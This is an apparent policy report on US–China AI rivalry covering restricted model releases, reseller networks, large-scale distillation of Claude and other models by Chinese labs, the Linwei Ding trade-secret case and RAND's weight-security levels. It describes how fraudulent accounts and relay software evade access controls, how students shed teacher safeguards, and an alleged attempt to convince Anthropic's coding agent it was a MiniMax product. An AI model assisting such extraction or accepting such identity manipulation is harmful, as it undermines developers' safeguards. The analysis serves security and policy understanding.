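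The incident shows how a limited release can fail even when the developer chooses its partners carefully, because each partner brings employees and suppliers the developer did not choose. Adding partners increases that risk, but leaving them out means that fewer organisations can repair their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries would join the original 50 or so once they met the company's security requirements. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools. Anthropic cannot vet that many as closely as it can vet 200 organisations. It planned to expand its Cyber Verification Program so that more organisations could use models of this strength for specific defensive tasks, and to release such models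 generally once its safeguards were strong enough to prevent misuse.

### Hard cases

Anthropic's rule restricts access to Claude by company ownership and user location, regardless of nationality. If a Chinese company owns most of a software firm in Singapore, the rule bars everyone who works there, including Singaporeans who have never been to China. A Chinese engineer at a firm that Singaporeans own and control can use Claude and would lose access only while visiting China. Ignoring nationality spares many people from suspicion, but the rule does nothing to stop an engineer who sends useful answers to a Chinese laboratory.

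Neither the country block nor the ownership rule affects a Chinese citizen who works for an American company in California. The export order of June 2026 did affect such a person if they were on a work visa, but not if they had a green card, although a green card does not show where a person's loyalties lie. Albergotti reported that the order would have barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models it named. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

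Resellers are hard to catch because the developer sees the reseller's account and location, not those of the customer in China. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI* summarises a House committee investigation that found sellers openly offering accounts on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions and 7,000 repeat purchases, at a fraction of the official price. Larger operators use "relay" software that collects customers' requests and forwards them through many accounts. Programmers had copied and modified two public versions of this software about 11,000 times. The committee named Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Peking University and Tsinghua University among the customers of such services.

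The sales figures do not show what the buyers did with Claude. Many may only have wanted help with programming, while others may have collected answers in bulk to train a rival model. In either case, reselling access to people in China breaks Anthropic's terms, and the company can close the resellers' accounts. It can look for accounts that seem to serve many unrelated people, but a legitimate company that has built an app on Claude would have an account like that too. If Anthropic closes that company's account by mistake, all the app's users lose service.

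SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined Project Glasswing in the June expansion. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove it over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so at once, according to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* in Tom's Hardware. The carrier earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It also held a stake worth roughly $17 million in a joint venture formed in 2004 with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. The concern was mainly about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied having ties to China and said the anonymous allegations lacked "verified facts".

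No company rule covered SK Telecom, because its owners are not Chinese, so the government had to step in at short notice. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations before Anthropic told them it had admitted about 50 more, and Anthropic then took several days to provide the names, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.

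A mobile carrier is a natural target for spies, so there is a case for caution about its partners, but Mythos would also be useful for defending its network. The suspicion about its parent was also applied unevenly. SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received access in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware did not report that the White House had asked Anthropic to remove it. SK hynix and Samsung, which had joined at the same time, lost access only when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. When the government lifted the order after 18 days, 김 (2026) reported in *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제* that all three Korean companies were relieved for the time being.

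## Training Chinese models on American outputs

Some of the resellers' customers in China are laboratories that use the models' answers for distillation. US security agencies describe distillation as the core of how six Chinese companies develop AI. Several researchers who use the technique think it explains only part of those companies' progress.

### How distillation works

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's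 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

The work has four steps:

1. **Choose prompts.** The developer picks a skill the student lacks, such as repairing software, and writes or generates thousands of tasks that require it.
2. **Collect answers.** A program sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the replies. For hard problems, the developer also wants the teacher's reasoning, because it shows a method as well as a result.
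3. **Filter them.** The developer throws out wrong, repetitive and badly written answers. It can test computer code by running it, while essays may need another model to grade them.
4. **Train the student.** The student predicts each saved answer one token at a time. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more likely.

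If the prompt is $x$ and the saved answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training tries to reduce this quantity:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. If training raises that probability from 10% to 80%, the token's contribution to the total falls from about 2.3 to 0.2. Over millions of answers, these small corrections make the student respond more like the teacher.

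Google researchers introduced a more exact version in 2015, in which the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible output. Customers of a hosted model usually can't do this because they don't receive enough of those probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call today's practice "synthetic data".

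A developer can also use the teacher to clean other training data or grade the student's attempts at a task. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts both as distillation because the teacher's judgement shapes the student even if the student never sees the teacher's own solution.

### What the student gains

Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little good data. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert gives the example of a physics test on which American laboratories are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect worked solutions from an American model and use them as initial training data for its own. The new model may also pick up less useful habits, which is why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.

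Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that a developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some phases of building a model, but not to steal a whole one.

A student model does not necessarily inherit the teacher model's safeguards. A developer collecting examples of good code has little reason to collect refusals, and it can filter out any it receives. The developer could train its own safeguards, but copying the teacher's skills will not produce them.

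Choosing a teacher model is also difficult, because some teachers make the student worse. Lambert reports that the teams behind the best fully open training recipes have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

The biggest limit on training with another model's outputs is that much of a leading model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning. In the form most relevant here, a model tries a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The attempts need to come from the model being trained, since the point is to improve what that model does. A developer that bought a million of Claude's solutions would still have to pay for its own model to make millions of attempts.

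### When distillation is unauthorised

Most distillation breaks no rules. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, Toner notes, and CNAS mentions that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distilling its models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, learned from the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. American companies learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says Western laboratories use them as teachers, and cites the American start-up Thinking Machines as an example. (Sequoia invests in AI companies.)

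A company can break an American AI developer's rules by how it uses a model's answers or by how it gets them. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission. Opening accounts under false names or getting around a country block breaks the access rules, whatever the customer does with the answers. A Chinese laboratory that buys Claude's answers through a reseller to train a rival model breaks both kinds of rule.

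CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction, at scale, for a foreign adversary or organisations under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that trained a rival to Claude on Claude's answers would break the same contract term but fall outside this definition. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers once worried a good deal about such terms, but that no smaller developer had faced any action over them.

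### The accusations against DeepSeek, 2025 to early 2026

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Later that month, OpenAI said DeepSeek might have improperly used the outputs of OpenAI's models. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation and that it was "possible" intellectual property theft had occurred. Fortune (2025) noted that Sacks gave no details of the evidence.

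DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They also said R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of about $6 million for the base model it was built on.

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the Select Committee on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, and said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions, according to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. This is better evidence than Sacks offered, because it concerns particular accounts and conduct. It shows that DeepSeek employees wanted unauthorised access, but not how much the outputs of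 OpenAI's models improved any DeepSeek model.

At about the same time, Google also reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract Gemini's reasoning. Google did not name the company responsible.

### Anthropic's report on three companies

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in Washington, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total.

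The three companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot also sought help with data analysis, computer vision and models that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished ones. It also asked for politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

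Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution. It had compared IP addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

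That rapid switch is hard to explain as ordinary customer behaviour. The links to named staff would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine them, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. It also had to decide which exchanges to count, because resellers mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Anthropic also used the report to argue that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip controls. It wrote that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with all three companies and already supported those controls.

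### The September advisory

The government adopted the accusation in April 2026, when the White House memo NSTM-4 described "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

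SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the charges against each company. Alibaba allegedly used answers from Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models at customer service and multi-step tasks. StepFun allegedly wanted programming skills for its Step 4 model. Z.ai allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. MiniMax allegedly tried to persuade Anthropic's coding agent that it was a MiniMax product.

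The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of R1 and V3, and listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models it had used. But those three came out months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, so they could have helped only with later versions. Some of the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the original versions. The list therefore does little to settle the argument of January 2025.

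The agencies said Moonshot had extracted data from 18 American models and used Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Lambert had already argued that Fable 5 arrived too late to have had much effect on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Both claims could be true if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but had little time to train on them.

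The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated them. The documents Reuters reviewed also contain no instruction to companies to distil American models, though they encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes another Reuters review, of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had also used OpenAI and Anthropic outputs to train Chinese systems. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some Chinese researchers have developed ways to hide evidence of copying. These papers and patents are useful evidence because they do not depend on American companies'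 private records, but they can describe systems that no military unit has used.

### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. A busy programmer could have that many in a few weeks, so an account that looks normal on its own may be part of a very large collection effort.

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. At 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each, 16 million would produce 16 to 32 billion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is plausible for long programming tasks, and arrived at 150 to 400 billion. The two assumptions give these amounts for each company:

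| Company | Exchanges | Tokens at 1,000–2,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000–25,000 per exchange |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13–26 billion | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4–6.8 billion | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15–0.3 billion | 1.5–3.8 billion |

These amounts are small compared with the text used in pretraining, the long first phase of training. Toner describes pretraining datasets as containing several trillion words. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, 32 billion tokens would be about 0.2% of the total, and 400 billion would be less than 3%.

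Supervised fine-tuning, the later phase in which a model learns to imitate good answers, needs much less data. Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens for it, and CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Even on the lower assumption, MiniMax could have collected about as much as Olmo 3 used. That could matter a good deal to a model's programming skills, though MiniMax would discard some of the data, and some of the tokens would be its own prompts rather than Claude's answers.

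CNAS overstates the comparison. It says that even divided among the three companies, the collected data would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal third of Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times as large as the R1 set, and the companies did not collect equal amounts. DeepSeek's share would be smaller than the R1 set even if every exchange were 25,000 tokens long. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model.

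These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own services. The total across American companies is probably larger, but nobody has published a reliable estimate.

### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and said several other factors were at least as important.

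Part of the disagreement is over whether to ask how heavily a company distils American models or how much worse its own models would be without distillation. Evidence of heavy distillation doesn't answer the second question. A company could build its development process around American models' outputs and still owe most of its model's ability to its own pretraining and reinforcement learning. Even then, it might need those outputs to catch up on the newest skills.

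CNAS makes the fullest case that the effect is large. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not run such elaborate campaigns unless they were worthwhile. This is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a weak reason to think it helps a lot, because resellers charge a fraction of the official price and even a modest improvement could be worth the money.

The think tank also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned in their own paper that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Neither Wang nor the Shanghai researchers had an obvious reason to flatter American laboratories, so their remarks carry some weight. They suggest that the dependence is real but do not show how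 large it is.

The sharpest technical disagreement concerns reinforcement learning. CNAS argues that distillation gives a student model a better start, so it can solve more problems during reinforcement learning and learn more from them. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distilled answers provide an efficient start but argues that the large gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that distils other models. Beren argues that developers can do without the head start, citing a version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples of reasoning.

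Beren's example shows that a capable Chinese developer can build a reasoning model without copying American reasoning directly. But Beren calls this method less efficient, and a developer without good examples must spend more computing power on failed attempts. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so saving it could matter much more to them than to American companies.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears about whether distillation saves Chinese developers computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the output of one expensive query. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" because an American company's chips generate the data, and CNAS makes the same point. This saving is the best-supported benefit of distillation, and it can offset some of the effect of chip controls.

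There is less agreement about using American models as graders. CNAS thinks a strong grader could be very valuable for work that a simple program cannot check, such as converting a large codebase from one programming language to another. Lambert replies that such graders are unreliable and that running the strongest models throughout reinforcement learning would cost too much. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are too few for a major effort of this kind, though other companies may have run one undetected.

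Chan also cites Moonshot's design for handling up to a million tokens at once with much less computing and memory. Like DeepSeek's efficient design, it can't be explained by distillation, because American models' answers would not have given Moonshot the design. Chan adds that researchers from China made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022.

If American companies managed to cut off distillation completely, Chinese developers could pay experts to write training examples, as American companies already do through firms such as Scale and Mercor. Beren thinks China has plenty of people who could do the work, and that its laboratories use American models mainly because they are cheaper and easier to manage. CNAS sees the current weakness of China's expert-data industry as a sign of dependence. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*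 predicts a temporary setback that would be worst for independent laboratories and milder for large companies with their own data.

A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without answers from American models. CNAS acknowledges that outsiders lack the data to do this and that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores cannot replace the experiment, because Chinese models' relative strength in programming and mathematics may arise either because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies put more effort into them.

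The evidence so far indicates that distillation helps, especially for programming and for companies short of chips, but does not establish that it is the main reason China has kept up. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) considers chip controls the more effective tool, citing DeepSeek's V4. DeepSeek tried to train the model on Huawei chips, failed and returned to Nvidia's, which significantly delayed its release.

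### Is it theft?

American officials and companies often call unauthorised distillation theft, though Reuters describes distillation itself as legal. The question is whether the Chinese companies broke a law, as well as a contract, in how they obtained and used the American models' answers.

Breach of contract is the easiest case to make, though it is not usually what people mean by theft. If a company opened accounts under false names and trained a competing model on the answers, it broke at least two of Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic could sue for damages, but it would have to show who was behind the false names and collect from a company in China.

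Copyright law is a poor basis for challenging this training. American law protects only works with a human author, so there may be no copyright in a chatbot's answer for Anthropic to enforce. American AI companies also have reason to be careful with copyright claims, because they defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use, and it would be awkward to deny others the same defense. A California court accepted in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could qualify as fair use, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

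Trade secret law gives the companies a better argument. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It is unlawful to acquire a trade secret by improper means, including misrepresentation, but it is legal to work out how a lawfully obtained product works. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as improper acquisition.

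The argument is strongest when someone uses false accounts and trick prompts to extract reasoning that a model's developer hides. It is weaker for finished answers, which the developer sells to anyone who signs up. A court would also have to decide whether reasoning that a model writes out on request reveals a secret or is just another answer. Fudan scholars say there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's data infringes intellectual property.

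They also accuse the United States of double standards. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books. When Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories five months later, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, asked, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" The scholars add that the American programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted it only after outside developers noticed.

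The comparison with the books is fair as a criticism of Anthropic, but one company's piracy does not entitle another to open fraudulent accounts. The Cursor example is weaker, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use. Cursor's initial failure to disclose that it used Kimi was misleading, but Cursor did not need false accounts to get the model. Beren's comparison with paid experts has a similar flaw, because the experts American companies learn from agreed to provide their answers and were paid for them.

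Scholars at Fudan University argue that American companies call distillation theft to protect their investments, and that the US government has turned a technical practice into a security issue. But they concede that American measures could temporarily leave Chinese developers short of high-quality synthetic data and make the later stages of training more expensive. This fits the view that distillation is useful to Chinese developers but not the foundation of their work.

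China's government has been blunter in public than in private. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander", Uren reported. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft, according to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments. No court has ruled on when distillation becomes theft, so the offer obliged Beijing to do very little.

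## Theft of model weights and company secrets

Stealing Claude's weights would give a Chinese developer the model itself, whereas distilling Claude produces a different model with some of its skills. As of early December 2026, no American developer or government agency has publicly confirmed that China has stolen a frontier model's weights. In the best-documented theft from an American AI company, Google engineer Linwei Ding took plans for chips and data centres.

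### What a thief gets

To use a model, someone who has its weights needs only enough computing power to run it and its architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), according to RAND (2024), a research institute that interviewed 32 experts about protecting model weights. A thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Running a model costs very little compared with training one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

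The developer can't monitor a stolen model or keep its safeguards in place. The thief can also distil it without needing fake accounts or facing usage limits, using the full token probabilities that customers of hosted models rarely get. A Chinese company might hesitate to sell a stolen model because customers could recognise it, but an intelligence agency could use it privately without that risk.

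Stolen methods can reduce the computing power a developer needs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using methods eight months out of date would need twice the computing power for the same result. Researchers published many of those improvements, so the figure doesn't measure what a thief would gain from a laboratory's secrets. But it suggests why those secrets would be valuable to Chinese companies that can't buy enough chips.

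Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few closely watched servers. An important training method may take only a few lines of code, and the researchers who use it have to know it. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried about spies, but also about employees accidentally giving secrets away in casual conversations or conference talks.

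Chip designs are less immediately useful to a thief, because a stolen blueprint doesn't supply the manufacturing equipment that Chinese factories lack.

### The Linwei Ding case

Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

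Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that Ding, while still at Google, discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company called Rongshu and founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying he planned to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer. That was about eight months after the last upload, which suggests that Google had not noticed.

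Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024 and expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

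On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, having earlier found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, MLex reported. He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

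On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 for its losses, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

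In October, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing investor in start-ups. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of these entities' shares or debt. The law authorizing the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant trade-secret theft, so the sanctions did not depend on the espionage convictions.

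Advocates of tighter security had cited Ding's case as proof of state espionage. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told the Select Committee in April that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts, and that Ding had meant them to benefit China's national AI programme. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Since the August ruling, no conviction supports that account. The case is still good evidence that one employee can take a large quantity of valuable secrets for a private venture in China.

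### Has China stolen a frontier model?

RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irreversibly, and possibly a second. Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND did not link either leak to China.

Chinese hackers have also tried to get into American AI laboratories. Mahmood cited an OpenAI report that a Chinese espionage group had sent OpenAI employees deceptive, personalised emails. The emails show that the group was interested in OpenAI, but not that it sought or obtained model weights.

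The most alarming claim is that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. Mahmood testified that insiders believe this, citing an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, but did not identify a thief, model or date. Employees may know about thefts that their companies keep secret, but they may also be repeating one another's suspicions.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer might not discover such a theft for years, and might not announce it even then.

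The distillation campaigns are indirect evidence that some Chinese laboratories don't have stolen American weights. A company with its own copy of Claude could generate all the answers it wanted, so it would have little reason to pay resellers or open thousands of fake accounts. A Chinese intelligence agency might still have stolen a model and kept it to itself.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's study gave Washington much of its vocabulary for discussing laboratory security. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing employees, and defined five levels of protection based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

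| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login and access records |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights, stored only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Software that makes weights harder to copy, and closer monitoring of staff access |
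| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights isolated from outside networks, except when serving customers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights took up one byte, the file would be 2.8 terabytes. A connection carrying a billion bits a second could send it in just over six hours. Hardware that capped the connection at ten million bits a second would make that take 26 days, giving the security team more time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very effective without hampering legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use.

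The experts also disagreed about how much security is enough. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing could significantly hinder a leading state's highest-priority operations. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, begins to set out detailed requirements, but companies still have to build data centres that meet them.

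The newest public account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), reported on 5 December that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. Because the levels are cumulative, a company below SL3 could lack a few of the required measures or many. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees rather than China's best hackers, so the relevant target is SL5 if Beijing treats frontier weights as a top priority.

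### Who should secure the laboratories?

Developers already have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's security chief as saying in 2023 that protecting "that one file" took up almost half of the job. But a developer doesn't bear all the harm when a dangerous model is stolen. If hackers use it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer too, so a developer may reasonably spend less on security than the public would want.

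Government agencies can help because they know things about foreign spies that companies don't. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, along with CAISI, work with leading developers to protect their technology from hackers, insiders and other threats. Its plans for military and intelligence computing also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. In April 2026 the White House said it would share intelligence with AI companies about distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

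Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July that this was not enough. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (Defense One, 2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat, partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away. The article also reports that the White House has told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one in its orders on quantum computing.

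Better intelligence would help a company respond to a known threat, but unlike a mandatory standard, it wouldn't oblige the company to spend money on security. A mandatory standard would also keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage to rivals that save money by neglecting security. However, RAND presented its security levels as guidance rather than a compliance regime, because the right measures depend on a company's systems and change quickly. A company could comply with a fixed checklist and still be insecure. Requiring independent testers to try to extract the weights, as RAND recommends at SL4, would reveal more about a company's security than paperwork would.

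Strict security also slows research. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Protecting methods is even more disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stopping the most capable states from stealing them could require isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel, remote work and communication. A laboratory that adopted all these measures might lose part of its lead.

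The case for mandatory rules is therefore strongest at SL3, which protects against criminals and insiders and which an ordinary company can achieve. SL4 and SL5 would need government support and perhaps years of construction, so a legal deadline alone would achieve little. A company could also protect its weights more strictly than its methods, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, which would spare most researchers the worst restrictions.

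### Screening foreign-born staff

Ding's nationality can seem like a reason to keep Chinese citizens, or all foreigners, away from frontier models. The export order of June 2026 briefly denied access to all of Anthropic's foreign employees. Mahmood points out that Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and that Chinese spies put heavy pressure on researchers abroad. These are real risks, especially for people with family in China.

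American AI depends heavily on researchers educated in China. Mahmood cites 2022 data showing that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American laboratories and research institutions took their first degrees there. Suppose a laboratory employed 1,000 researchers, with the same share educated in China, and three of them were passing secrets to Beijing. Excluding everyone with a Chinese first degree would remove about 380 people, including some American citizens, and at least 377 of them would not have been passing secrets.

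Many of those 377 people would look for work elsewhere, and some would find it at Chinese laboratories. They would bring years of experience, including methods they could remember without copying any files. Excluding them could therefore give China some of the knowledge that the exclusion was meant to protect.

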